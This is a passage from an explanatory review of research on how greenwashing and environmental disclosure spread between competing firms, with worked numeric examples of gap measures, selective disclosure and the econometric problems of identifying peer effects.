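# Imitation and competition in corporate environmental claims, and in AI developers' safety claims

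## What greenwashing is and why firms copy each other

Greenwashing is the use of false, vague or selective claims to make a firm's conduct look better for the environment than it is. The claims may appear in advertising, packaging, annual reports or pledges. Firms watch what their rivals publish and often publish something similar, so researchers in management, accounting and finance have asked whether environmental claims, and exaggeration in them, spread from firm to firm. AI developers now face a parallel charge of safety-washing, which means overstating how much their conduct makes AI safer.

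Disclosure is the information a firm publishes about its environmental or social conduct, whether or not a rule requires it. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the older name for the duties a firm accepts towards people other than its shareholders. ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance matters on which agencies rate firms for investors. *企业ESG“漂绿”行为研究* (Yang, Liu and Pan, 2026), a Chinese review of research on ESG greenwashing, traces the term ESG to *Who Cares Wins*, a 2004 report by the United Nations Global Compact. Among companies listed on mainland China's exchanges, the share publishing reports on their environmental or social conduct rose from under 2% in 2006 to 45% in 2024.

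DWS, the asset-management arm of Deutsche Bank, is a clear case of greenwashing. It claimed that half of its assets met ESG standards, but investigators found that a large part of its supposedly green assets had never gone through ESG screening. DWS was fined 25 million euros, which Yang and colleagues describe as a European record for false claims in green finance.

Scholars define greenwashing slightly differently. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines a greenwashing firm as one that performs badly on the environment and communicates positively about that performance. In this scheme, a poor performer that keeps quiet is a "silent brown" firm, and it becomes a greenwasher when it starts to advertise its greenness. A firm can also become a greenwasher if its performance worsens while its old claims stand. *No End in Sight?* (Montgomery, Lyon and Barg, 2023) defines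 greenwashing more widely, as "any communication that misleads people into adopting overly positive beliefs" about an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. This definition includes a fairly clean firm that exaggerates. It suits the study of imitation better, since a clean firm can exaggerate in response to a rival as easily as a dirty one can.

Estimates of how common greenwashing is depend heavily on how strict the test is. The consultancy TerraChoice surveyed products in 2008 and 2009 and found that over 95% had at least one of its "seven sins of greenwashing", which range from false claims to vague ones. A test that nearly every product fails cannot separate serious cases from mild ones, which is one reason many researchers now measure the gap between what a firm says and what it does.

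### Selective disclosure and decoupling

Selective disclosure means publishing flattering facts and leaving out damaging ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 public companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They describe firms that report their relatively harmless impacts to appear transparent while masking their true performance.

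Every sentence in such a report can be true. China Shenhua, a coal company, wrote in its ESG report for 2022 that it had had no major environmental incident that year. Yang and colleagues point out that the company and its subsidiaries received more than 20 million yuan in environmental fines in the same year, the highest total in the Chinese coal industry. Several carmakers achieve a similar effect by reporting the greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but omitting all other indirect emissions, which may be the largest share.

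Decoupling means adopting a policy on paper without changing practice. DWS is an example, because the ESG label was in place but much of the screening behind it was missing. Outsiders can often detect selective disclosure by comparing a firm's report with public records, such as a register of fines. Decoupling is harder to detect because the evidence is usually inside the firm.

Decoupling can also begin in good faith. Delmas and Burbano point to organisational inertia, where a chief executive sincerely announces a green policy but a large, old company may take years to change its processes. For a time, outsiders cannot tell a slow firm from an insincere one. With a net-zero pledge, a promise to bring carbon emissions down to a balance of zero by some future date, that time can be decades. Montgomery and colleagues call unsupported promises of this kind "futurewashing", and they admit that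 their 2015 review did not anticipate them.

Both forms matter for imitation because a firm can see a rival's report but cannot easily see the rival's conduct. The report is also much quicker to copy than the conduct.

### Three reasons to copy a rival

A peer effect is a change in one firm's behaviour caused by the behaviour of comparable firms, known as its peer group. Researchers may define this group by industry, product, region or shared directors. Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence of a peer effect, and the reasons a firm might copy others help show what better evidence would look like.

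*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they believe have better information. In rivalry-based theories, they imitate to keep level with competitors or to limit rivalry. Research on corporate responsibility usually adds legitimacy, the wish to be seen as a normal and acceptable organisation.

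One motive for copying is learning, in which a firm treats other firms' choices as evidence of what they know. Suppose a mid-sized chemical company cannot tell whether its buyers care about emissions reports, and has weak evidence that they do not. Two larger companies with better market research then start to publish reports. The mid-sized company reasonably supposes that they know something, disregards its own evidence and publishes too. A fourth company sees three publishers and finds the case for publishing even stronger, although the third added no new information by copying the first two. If the first two misjudged their buyers, the whole industry can repeat their mistake.

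On this account, less informed firms copy better informed ones, and seldom the reverse. Copying should be strongest where the payoff is uncertain and should fade as firms gain their own experience. It does not require direct competition, since a company can learn from a foreign firm it will never compete with.

Firms that seek legitimacy copy what has become normal, whether or not it is profitable, so the number of firms already following a practice should matter more to them than how well it has served any of those firms. Misani (2010), in *The convergence of corporate social responsibility practices*, asked why responsible firms settle on a standard set of practices when standing out might give them an advantage. Misani argued that pressure to conform, rather than pressure to perform, very often drives them, and that stakeholders' requests can force even a firm that wants to innovate into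 passive imitation. If so, researchers should not expect above-average returns for responsible firms in industries where this conformist kind of CSR dominates. Legitimacy is also the motive that leaves the most room for decoupling, because a firm that only wants to look normal can do so with the document alone.

In the rivalry explanation, firms copy to avoid losing customers or investors to a competitor that has already moved. A firm only has to fear that buyers will notice the difference, even if it doesn't think the competitor is well informed or care what is normal elsewhere. Copying should therefore be concentrated among firms that sell to the same customers or seek the same capital, and stronger where competition is tighter. Machokoto and colleagues used a similar prediction to study research and development. They found that a firm's spending responds significantly to its peers' spending,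 then tested the rivalry explanation by separating firms facing high product-market competition from those facing low competition. Researchers can divide publishers of environmental reports in the same way.

Real firms can have all of these motives at once. Misani also considers strategic cooperation, and examines a scheme in which steel companies shared knowledge so that poor performers would cut their carbon dioxide emissions. Practices converge in that case because the firms agreed that they should, rather than because one firm matched another.

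### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

The argument from legitimacy owes most to *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983), one of the best-known articles in sociology. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell were then at Yale, where Powell used to see colourfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. The two sociologists asked why organisations also grow alike, a process they named isomorphism. Paradoxically, they argued, once organisations form a recognisable field, rational people make them more and more similar while trying to change them. They identified three mechanisms.

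Coercive isomorphism, in DiMaggio and Powell's definition, stems from political influence and the problem of legitimacy. Organisations comply with the demands of governments and other powerful bodies. The Shanghai Stock Exchange, for instance, has required certain listed companies to publish social responsibility reports since 2008. Compliance can be superficial. Yang and colleagues cite Lin and co-authors (2024), who found that after countries introduced broad disclosure mandates, firms published more environmental and social information but also more boilerplate and vague language.

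Mimetic isomorphism results from "standard responses to uncertainty": organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem legitimate or successful. Environmental claims involve plenty of uncertainty. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, charged the retailer Kmart over disposable plates sold as biodegradable. The plates may well have broken down in compost, but most such plates go to landfills, incinerators or recycling plants, where they would not break down. The FTC conceded that even fresh produce might fail this standard in a landfill. A marketing department unsure what "biodegradable" means in law has good reason to look at how competitors word their packaging.

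Normative isomorphism is associated with professionalisation. People with the same training who belong to the same associations carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. Two companies whose sustainability managers took the same courses may produce near-identical reports even if neither has read the other's.

Only the mimetic mechanism is a peer effect in the sense used above. A new rule or a shared profession can make firms alike without any of them reacting to another, so counting matching reports does not separate the three mechanisms. Mimetic isomorphism also overlaps with learning, since both start from uncertainty. A firm that is learning wants the right answer, whereas a conforming firm will settle for an acceptable one and may therefore keep a common practice that turns out to be unprofitable.

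DiMaggio and Powell gave competition a small role, arguing that the state and the professions had replaced the marketplace as the driver of bureaucratisation. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, in *Competition or Imitation?*, contrast this tradition with ecological theory, which treats organisations somewhat as biologists treat species and begins by asking why they differ so much. In that theory competition has the opposite effect to imitation, making organisations more different. Applied to green claims, this suggests that a firm whose rival has a strong environmental reputation might compete on price instead and say nothing about the environment. The hypothesis that rivalry leads firms to copy each other could therefore be wrong, and in some markets it probably is.

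### Competitors among the drivers of greenwashing

Delmas and Burbano list competitors among many drivers of greenwashing, but in their view the main one is weak regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission brought 37 environmental cases from 1990 to 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. The other drivers outside the firm are campaign groups, the media, consumers and investors. Those inside it are its size and industry, its incentives and ethical climate, its inertia, and poor communication between departments such as marketing and product development. Individual managers contribute optimism, impatience and a habit of making decisions in isolation. On competitors, they reason that firms model themselves on others in their industry that look more legitimate or successful, and that some may talk about green practices for fear of falling behind. Their example is the Swiss bank UBS,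 which adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it lagged behind its competitors in public commitments. They infer that as positive talk becomes common in an industry, its poor performers become more likely to greenwash. This inference treats environmental performance as fixed, on the ground that a firm can change its words faster than its conduct, so any poor performer that starts talking positively is a greenwasher by definition. Without that assumption, a bank that publishes a stricter policy might also go on to change its lending. The UBS case is decent evidence that one firm's commitment can prompt another's, but not that UBS exaggerated.

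### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose three of ten steelmakers have published net-zero pledges, and two years later eight have. The pledges spread from firm to firm if the five latecomers pledged because the first three had. But the number could also rise to eight without imitation if a large customer or a government asked all ten for a pledge.

Pledges can spread without greenwashing, as they would if the five latecomers built the cleaner furnaces they promised. If the latecomers pledge and carry on as before, greenwashing spreads too. It can also spread without new pledges, when a company that already publishes a report sees a competitor get away with inflated figures and begins to inflate its own.

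Stronger competition could raise or lower the amount of overstatement even if no firm copies another. Ten steelmakers with shrinking margins might each decide separately to promise more than they can afford. Competition might instead reduce overstatement, because a company that has paid for real emissions cuts has a strong reason to expose a competitor that has only announced them.

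## Measuring the gap between what a firm says and what it does

To study whether overstatement spreads, researchers need to measure it for every firm in every year. Most studies subtract a performance score from a disclosure score, check whether a firm leaves out its most harmful impacts, or analyse the wording of its reports. The choice of method matters greatly for studying imitation, because one popular method can give the same result whether a whole industry exaggerates or no firm in it does.

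### Disclosure score minus performance score

Rating agencies already sell scores for how much firms disclose and how well they perform, so researchers can easily use the difference between the two to measure the gap. Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, did this for 1,925 large companies from 47 countries and territories. They define greenwashers as firms that publish large quantities of ESG data but perform poorly. They took disclosure scores from Bloomberg, which tracks more than 900 indicators and gives a firm up to 100 points for the amount of data it publishes, whether favorable or not. They took performance scores from Asset4, a Thomson Reuters database that grades each firm from 0 to 100 relative to the other firms in the database.

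Subtracting one raw score from the other would not work. The average performance score in the sample was 58 and the average disclosure score was 33, so most firms would look modest. Yu and colleagues therefore standardised both scores, which means taking a firm's distance from the average and dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much firms differ. With D for disclosure and P for performance, the formula is:

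gap = (D − average D) / (standard deviation of D) − (P − average P) / (standard deviation of P)

Three invented cement makers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have an average disclosure score of 40, with a standard deviation of 20, and an average performance score of 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Alder scores 60 on disclosure, so its standardised disclosure is (60 − 40) / 20 = 1. It scores 50 on performance, so its standardised performance is (50 − 60) / 10 = −1. Alder's gap is its standardised disclosure minus its standardised performance, or 1 − (−1) = 2.

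| Firm | Disclosure | Performance | Standardised disclosure | Standardised performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 50 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Birch | 40 | 70 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Cedar | 20 | 60 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A positive gap counts as greenwashing. Researchers often call a negative gap "brownwashing", meaning the firm understates its achievements. Birch and Cedar have the same gap, although Birch performs well and publishes a moderate amount, while Cedar is an average performer and publishes little.

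A high gap doesn't prove that a firm has misled anyone. Bloomberg counts bad news too, so a heavy polluter that publishes its whole record, including spills, would get a high gap. Yu and colleagues interpret a positive gap as a sign that a firm may be hiding poor performance behind a mass of data. That will sometimes be true, but the score cannot distinguish those firms from candid ones.

The gap can also reflect matters that have little to do with the environment. Firms in Japan and South Korea had relatively high disclosure scores and poor performance scores, so many of them look like greenwashers. But their performance was weakest in governance, where Japanese firms averaged 11 out of 100 and South Korean firms 13, against 51 for the whole sample. A company with a poorly rated board could easily have a positive gap even if its factories were clean.

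### If every firm exaggerates, no score moves

Suppose that a year later all three cement makers raise their disclosure scores by 20 points, to 80, 60 and 40, and change nothing else. The average rises to 60 and the standard deviation stays at 20, so Alder's standardised disclosure is still (80 − 60) / 20 = 1, and no firm's gap changes. The gaps also stay the same if each firm instead raises its original score by half, to 90, 60 and 30, because the average then rises to 60 and the standard deviation to 30.

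Measuring each firm against the group average creates a serious problem for the study of imitation. If firms copy each other's exaggeration thoroughly, the average moves with them, and the measure cannot detect the change.

Partial imitation causes a different error. If only Cedar copies Alder, raising its disclosure from 20 to 60, Cedar's gap rises from −1 to about 0.6, as it should. But Alder's gap falls from 2 to about 1.6 and Birch's from −1 to about −2.2, although neither firm changed anything. The gaps in a group always add up to zero, so when one rises the others must fall on average. This creates a negative link in tests of whether a firm's gap follows its rivals' gaps, which can hide real imitation. The distortion is small if the group used for standardising is much larger than the peer group.

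Li, Lin and Zhu (2024), in *The effect of CEO's compensation in driving corporate ESG greenwashing*, measured the gap between disclosure and performance scores for Chinese listed firms from 2013 to 2022, standardising both scores within each industry. The average gap was −0.356, which they took to mean that greenwashing in China is relatively low overall. The score is relative, so it can't support that conclusion. Had they standardised both scores over exactly the firms they studied, the average would have been zero however much those firms exaggerated. One possible reason for the negative average is that the agency supplying the performance scores covers more firms than Bloomberg, which supplies the disclosure scores. If the firms that Bloomberg covers perform better than the rest, their standardised performance will average more than zero while their standardised disclosure averages zero.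 The paper's main finding, that firms whose chief executives earn more in cash have larger gaps, doesn't depend on the average, because it compares firms with one another.

In one check, Li and colleagues also count every firm with a gap above zero as a greenwasher. On a relative scale, some firms must be above the average, so this rule will label them greenwashers even in an industry where every firm reports honestly.

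Liu and Tuyon (2025), in *Bank-firm relationships and corporate ESG greenwashing*, describe their gap as a firm's percentile rank for disclosure minus its percentile rank for performance. The average rank is always close to 50, so this measure can't detect a rise in disclosure that all firms share.

Keeping the first year's average and standard deviation partly fixes this. With the old average of 40 and standard deviation of 20, the cement makers' new disclosure scores become 2, 1 and 0, and their gaps become 3, 0 and 0. The average gap rises from 0 to 1, which is the shared inflation. This works for disclosure because Bloomberg counts published data, so its scores can rise for every firm at once. But Asset4's performance scores compare firms with each other, so an industry that really cleaned up might show little improvement, and its new, truthful claims would look like exaggeration.

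A researcher who later subtracts each industry's average for the year also undoes the repair. Yu and colleagues subtracted sector averages because the gap varied widely between sectors, with a high of 0.15 in materials. This suits their question, which is what kind of firm greenwashes more than others in its sector, but it removes any exaggeration shared by the whole sector.

### Reporting the harmless impacts

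*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* introduced a measure that doesn't use a group average at all. It starts from a list of the environmental indicators that are relevant to a firm, such as greenhouse gases, water use or releases of arsenic, and compares two proportions:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage those indicators cover

Alder reports 8 of its 10 relevant indicators but leaves out greenhouse gases, so the eight account for only 30% of its damage. Its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Birch reports only three indicators, but they include greenhouse gases and account for 70% of its damage, so it scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Cedar reports nothing and scores 0 − 0 = 0. A firm that reported all ten would get the same score, 1 − 1 = 0.

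| Firm | Indicators disclosed | Damage covered | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 of 10 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Birch | 3 of 10 | 70% | −0.4 |
| Cedar | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 |

Scores can range from just above −1 to just below 1. A company that disclosed 99 of 100 indicators but hid one representing 10,000 times as much harm as each of the others would score 0.98.

The data come from Trucost, a company that estimates the environmental costs of businesses. Trucost divides a firm's revenue among 464 industries and uses national pollution registers to work out which of more than 700 indicators apply to it. It then estimates how much the firm emits and consumes, and prices the harm ($31 per ton of greenhouse gas in the version the study used). Finally, it checks which worldwide figures the firm has published. A firm that admits releasing arsenic but doesn't say how much gets no credit.

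Shared inflation does show up in this measure. If Birch and Cedar copied Alder's choice of indicators and their damage had the same make-up as Alder's, all three would score 0.5, and the group's average would rise from about 0.03 to 0.5.

The measure is much harder to fail than TerraChoice's "seven sins" test. Across the companies in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, the average score was −0.10, so the typical firm disclosed its more harmful impacts rather than its less harmful ones. In *Does religiosity influence corporate greenwashing behavior?*, Gomes, Marsat and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to 601 US firms from 2005 to 2019 and found a positive score in 10.4% of observations. Arouri, El Ghoul and Gomes also used it in their study of competition.

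Researchers use several versions of the score, and the choice can change the result. Gomes and colleagues used one that records only whether the score is above zero and another that keeps positive scores but sets negative ones to zero. In both, firms based in more religious US counties greenwashed less. When they measured the size of the mismatch in either direction, the link with religion was no longer significant. Setting negative scores to zero discards information that is useful for studying imitation, because a firm that moves from −0.4 to −0.1 has become more selective but counts as zero both times.

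A negative score is also weak evidence of modesty. Birch may report its greenhouse gases only because investors or regulators ask every cement maker for them, and in cement that one figure covers most of the damage. The main result of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* is that dirtier firms disclose less selectively, which the paper attributes to the closer scrutiny they face. Some of this result may instead come from heavy emitters whose damage is mostly greenhouse gas, and who get a low score by reporting a single number. The study controls for each firm's industry and for whether its home country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which should remove part of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

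Under this measure, a company gets full credit for disclosing a figure even if the figure is false. Trucost's estimates rely on revenue and typical emissions for an industry, so they can miss a plant that is unusually clean or dirty. Only figures for actual impacts count, so an empty net-zero pledge doesn't affect a company's score.

### Analysing the wording of reports

Measuring pledges and vague language requires analyzing text. The simplest method is to count green words, but this gives "we hope to reduce emissions" the same score as "we reduced emissions". A greenwasher's report is also likely to contain many green words, so researchers who use the count to measure disclosure are partly measuring greenwashing.

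A better method sorts the green terms into promotional ones and ones that describe real action, then divides the first number by the second plus one:

text ratio = promotional terms / (terms describing action + 1)

Suppose Alder's report has 30 promotional terms and 5 that describe action. Its ratio is 30 / (5 + 1) = 5. Birch has 9 and 8, for a ratio of 9 / (8 + 1) = 1. Cedar has 4 and 0, for a ratio of 4 / (0 + 1) = 4. Adding one to the denominator prevents division by zero, but small counts can still give extreme results. Cedar barely mentions the environment, yet it scores almost as badly as Alder. Like selective disclosure, the ratio can rise for every firm at once. If all three doubled their promotional language, their ratios would become 10, 2 and 8.

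Sorting the terms takes the most work. People can do it, but not for thousands of long reports, so researchers have trained software classifiers to do it. People must still label a large set of examples by hand to train a classifier, and it may do badly on reports unlike those examples.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepGreen*, used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to do the sorting. They applied their system to 9,369 annual reports that companies listed in mainland China published between 2021 and 2023. They chose annual reports over sustainability reports because every investor has reason to read annual reports, and because auditors check the accounts in them but pay less attention to the green claims. Since 2021 the Chinese format for annual reports has also included a separate chapter on ESG.

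DeepGreen works in four stages. Ordinary software splits a report's environmental section into words. A language model picks out the green terms, then judges whether each one is symbolic or describes a substantial improvement. The last stage adds up these judgements for each company. A search step retrieves relevant material for the model at both of its stages. In the researchers' tests, the model gave fewer invented answers with this retrieval than when it was given a longer stretch of text. The researchers also checked random samples of the model's judgements and found them highly reliable at both stages.

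Even a model that sorts reliably cannot determine from the report alone whether a reported action took place, so a company that falsely claims to have a new filter gets credit for substance. Xu and colleagues therefore combine the result from the text with an agency's environmental rating to classify each firm as greenwashing or not. This replaces the agency's disclosure score but still depends on its assessment of performance.

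Environmental penalties are a more persuasive check because they come from outside both the reports and the ratings, and the firms DeepGreen identified as greenwashers tended to receive more of them. The link was weaker among large firms and among firms with substantial green assets, which the researchers suggest may serve as a shield. They also argue that greenwashing itself causes penalties. Despite the several statistical methods they used, this is harder to accept, because a polluting factory gives a company a reason to talk about the environment and a regulator a reason to fine it.

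### Where the performance data come from

A measure of the gap between what a firm says and what it does is only as reliable as the evidence on what it does. Rating agencies often rely partly on what firms publish about themselves, and much of that information is unaudited. If an agency believes an exaggerated report, the firm's performance score rises along with its disclosure score, and the measured gap can shrink.

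Suppose the three cement makers have their original scores again, and Alder inflates its report, raising its disclosure score from 60 to 80. If its performance score correctly stays at 50, its gap rises slightly, from 2 to about 2.1. But if the agency accepts the new claims and raises Alder's performance score to 60, the gap falls to about 1.7, so Alder looks more honest even though it exaggerates more.

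Agencies also disagree about what good performance is. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* argues that most ESG agencies look at a subset of indicators that reflects their cultural norms, ideological preferences and competitive position against other agencies. Huazheng, the Chinese agency that supplied performance scores to Li and colleagues, includes work on poverty and rural development. A cement maker could therefore improve its Huazheng score by paying for village projects without cutting emissions, while its score from an agency that looked only at pollution would not change.

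Such disagreement can reverse a result. Suppose a second agency gives Alder 70 for performance, Birch 50 and Cedar 60. The gaps change from 2, −1 and −1 to 0, 1 and −1. Birch is now the only greenwasher, though it looked modest with the first agency's scores.

One precaution is to repeat a study with scores from several agencies. Liu and Tuyon built three versions of their gap measure for 4,454 Chinese companies, using disclosure scores from Bloomberg and from CSMAR, a Chinese data provider. All three take performance scores from Huazheng, so they guard against disagreement between agencies about how much a firm discloses, but not about how well it performs. Xu and colleagues consider the agencies fairly reliable on performance but doubt their disclosure scores, because an agency's criteria for disclosure may not match what a researcher wants to measure. Together, the two papers suggest replacing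 each score with another agency's at least once.

Some researchers avoid ratings and count accusations, such as critical news stories or complaints from campaign groups. RepRisk, a data company, collects such incidents every day from over 100,000 media sources in 23 languages. A firm cannot edit this record as it can its own report. But the number of accusations also depends on how much attention the firm gets. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* cites research finding that oil companies with low ratings for social responsibility attracted more attention when they had spills than other oil companies did. A small company that no journalist follows can mislead its customers for years and have no recorded accusations.

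Accusations are especially risky as evidence of imitation. After a newspaper exposes one cement maker, its reporters may well investigate the others, and accusations would appear across the industry within months even if every firm had been exaggerating independently for a decade.

### Choosing a measure

A researcher can test whether claims spread without measuring the gap between what firms say and what they do. It is enough to count what each firm discloses, for example with the 26-point index that Hu, Hao and Yu use, as long as a rise in the count isn't treated as a rise in greenwashing.

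Testing whether overstatement spreads requires a measure that can rise for every firm at once. Selective disclosure suits questions about reported pollution, and the text ratio suits vague language and promises. A standardised gap can work if the researcher fixes the scale in the first year and has a performance score that can also rise or fall for the whole industry. A gap standardised against each year's industry averages is close to useless for this purpose. It works much better for comparing firms with their rivals, for instance to find out whether independent directors restrain exaggeration, as Yu and colleagues concluded they do.

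Standardising the gap within each industry creates a further problem for research on competition, which often compares whole industries. The average gap is then zero in every industry, whether it has one producer or fifty, so the measure cannot show whether competition affects the general level of exaggeration. To detect such an effect, researchers have to standardise across industries or use a measure such as selective disclosure, and then account separately for some industries having much more to hide.

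## Telling imitation apart from shared causes

To test for a peer effect, a researcher must first decide which firms are peers, and the result can depend on that choice. The researcher then has to separate imitation from causes the peers share, such as new rules and market trends.

### Who counts as a peer

Most studies define peer groups by industry codes, which sort companies by their main business. Leary and Roberts (2014), in *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, used three-digit codes to group 9,126 US companies into 217 industries, with a median of eight firms per industry in a given year. When they tried broader codes, their measure of peers' fortunes clustered around zero, because the good and bad luck of single firms cancels out in a large group. A very broad peer group therefore leaves little variation to study.

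Industry codes also give every firm in a group the same peers. Hoberg and Phillips instead made a separate list of peers for each firm by comparing the products companies describe in their filings. Alder and Birch can be peers, and so can Birch and Cedar, even if Alder and Cedar are not. *Peer Effects in Corporate Diversification* used these lists to test whether US firms enter new lines of business because their rivals do. When the share of diversified peers rose by one standard deviation, a firm became 6% more likely to diversify. The effect was stronger where competition was intense, and the study found no support for learning from rivals as the reason.

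A researcher can also define peers by region. Firms in one region may sell different things but share a government, local newspapers and a pool of workers. These shared causes can make the firms' claims similar without imitation, so regional peers need especially careful handling.

Another approach is to trace personal ties between companies' leaders. Alves (2020), in *Social Networks and Corporate Social Responsibility*, linked large US companies whose directors or top executives had served together, been active in the same clubs or charities, or taken the same type of degree at the same university at about the same time. A firm with average CSR raised it by 16% when its social peers' average rose by one standard deviation. Cao, Liang and Zhan estimated a comparable effect among industry rivals, using close shareholder votes. Alves attributes the spread to learning, because it was stronger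 where managers' pay was more closely tied to shareholders' interests.

The two studies point to different motives, rivalry in one and learning in the other. Part of the difference may come from the behaviour being studied, but the peer groups matter too. Alves looked only at social peers in other industries, and firms in different industries have little reason to fear losing customers to each other.

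Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proved that the data cannot reveal the right peer group. Suppose a researcher knows the grades, ability and ethnicity of a set of students. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the theory that students mirror their peers, but if ethnicity alone is assumed to define the peer group, the same data will fit the theory that peers have no influence.

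Researchers therefore need outside evidence of which companies watch which others. A good example is the internal report in which UBS compared its climate commitments with its competitors'. Few companies publish such reports, so most studies assume a peer group and check whether the result holds with a different one.

### The peer-average model

The standard model assumes that a firm's claim depends on the average claim of its peers, on its own traits, on its peers' traits and on a shock that affects the whole group. Taking size as the only trait, the model is:

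claim = a + b × peers' average claim + c × peers' average size + d × own size + group shock + chance

The coefficient b measures imitation. If b is 0.3, a firm raises its claim by 0.3 points when its peers' average claim rises by one point and nothing else changes. c measures how a firm responds to its peers' characteristics, as when a small firm publishes more because its rivals are large and well known. d measures the effect of the firm's own size, and a is a constant.

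Only b measures a peer effect in claims. A positive c also means that a firm reacts to other firms, but it may be reacting to its rivals' size or spending power without having read their reports. A group shock, or common shock, might be a disclosure rule that covers the whole industry.

Leary and Roberts use this model for corporate debt, with several traits and an extra term for each year. In their setting, as in environmental reporting, imitation is hard to tell apart from shared causes because researchers observe claims and sizes but not the shock, and because firms in a group influence each other at the same time.

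### The reflection problem

Manski's 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the difficulty of telling imitation apart from shared causes to watching a person and their reflection in a mirror. Without some knowledge of optics and human behaviour, an observer can't tell whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something outside moves both, however long they watch.

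Firms pose the same problem because Alder's claim is part of the average that influences Birch, and Birch's claim is part of the average that influences Alder. In a large group, averaging the model over all the firms gives:

average claim = a + b × average claim + (c + d) × average size + group shock

The average claim appears on both sides. Solving for it and putting the result back into the first equation gives:

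claim = a / (1 − b) + d × own size + [(c + b × d) / (1 − b)] × average size + group shock / (1 − b) + chance

A researcher can estimate this equation, but the estimated effect of average size is a single number that depends on both b and c. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for own size and 0.5 for average size. These estimates fit an industry where firms don't imitate claims at all, with b = 0 and c = 0.5. They fit equally well an industry with a great deal of imitation, with b = 0.5 and c = 0, since (0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) is also 0.5.

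The group shock can also link firm size to claims. If regulators watch industries with large firms more closely, average firm size will be correlated with higher claims even when b and c are both zero.

A researcher might assume that peers' size has no direct effect, which sets c to zero. Manski showed that this helps only if the traits that define the groups and the traits that affect behaviour are "moderately" related. If every industry had the same average firm size, the model would predict the same average claim in every industry, leaving no differences from which to estimate the effect of peers. If all the firms in an industry were the same size, the effect of size could not be separated from the effect of peers. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the published version of the working paper, is the usual reference for the problem.

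### A rule that looks like imitation

Suppose a cement industry has five companies, and a new rule raises each one's disclosure score by 10 points. Each company ignores the others.

| Firm | Score before | Others' average before | Score after | Others' average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 28 | 30.5 | 38 | 40.5 |
| Birch | 29 | 30.25 | 39 | 40.25 |
| Cedar | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Elm | 31 | 29.75 | 41 | 39.75 |
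| Fir | 32 | 29.5 | 42 | 39.5 |

Over the ten observations, the correlation between a firm's score and the others' average is 0.94. The regression line, which is the straight line that best fits the data, has a slope of 0.98. If that slope were a peer effect, firms would be matching their peers almost point for point.

Angrist (2013) explains in *The Perils of Peer Effects* why such regressions are worthless as evidence of imitation. If the group average includes the firm, the slope is always exactly 1. If it leaves the firm out, the slope depends only on how much members of a group resemble each other, whatever the reason, and that resemblance is what the researcher wanted to explain.

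### How imitation enlarges a shock

Now suppose the five firms do imitate each other and b is 0.3. The rule first raises every score by 10 points. Each firm sees its peers' average rise by 10 and adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. That raises the average by another 3, so each firm adds 0.9, then 0.27, and so on. The total rise is 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14.3 points. Imitation multiplies a shock to the whole group by 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43.

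Someone who judges a rule only by comparing scores before and after it cannot tell whether the rule added 14.3 points directly, or added 10 points that firms then amplified by copying each other.

A shock to a single firm has a different effect. If only Alder had a reason to add 10 points, the other four would each end up about 1 point higher, and Alder would gain only another 0.3 from their response. Leary and Roberts calculated this amplification for company debt, where they estimated b at 0.727. In an industry of three firms, a change in one firm's circumstances affected its own debt 71% more than it would have without imitation. The amplification was 25% with eight firms and 8% with 26. These estimates are noisy and none is significantly different from zero, but the decline follows from the arithmetic, because each firm counts for less in a larger group.

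### A firm cannot be its own peer

A researcher who worries about the new rule may try to remove its effect by subtracting the group's average from every score in each year. This creates the same kind of negative link that distorts standardised gaps, and the "after" columns of the table show how strong it can be. Alder is 2 points below the group average of 40, and the other four firms average 0.5 above it. Fir is 2 points above, and the others average 0.5 below. In every row, the firm's distance from the group average is −4 times its peers' average distance, so a regression gives a slope of exactly −4.

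The slope of −4 comes from arithmetic, not from the firms' behaviour. Alder has the lowest score, so leaving it out raises the average of the rest. Five random scores would give the same slope, and so would the scores of five firms that imitated each other strongly. With n firms in the group, the slope is −(n − 1). Leary and Roberts note the same mechanical link in their measure of peers' share prices.

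Caeyers and Fafchamps (2016), in *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects*, show that leaving a firm out of its own peer group biases estimates of peer effects downwards. The bias is milder when the researcher removes only part of the group's movement, for example by subtracting a firm's average over several years. Shared causes usually push the estimate up, so a study can suffer from both errors, and the researcher can't tell from the estimate alone which is larger. Their correction doesn't need outside data, but it assumes limits on how shared causes work, which is usually what the researcher is unsure about.

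### Lagged averages and fixed effects

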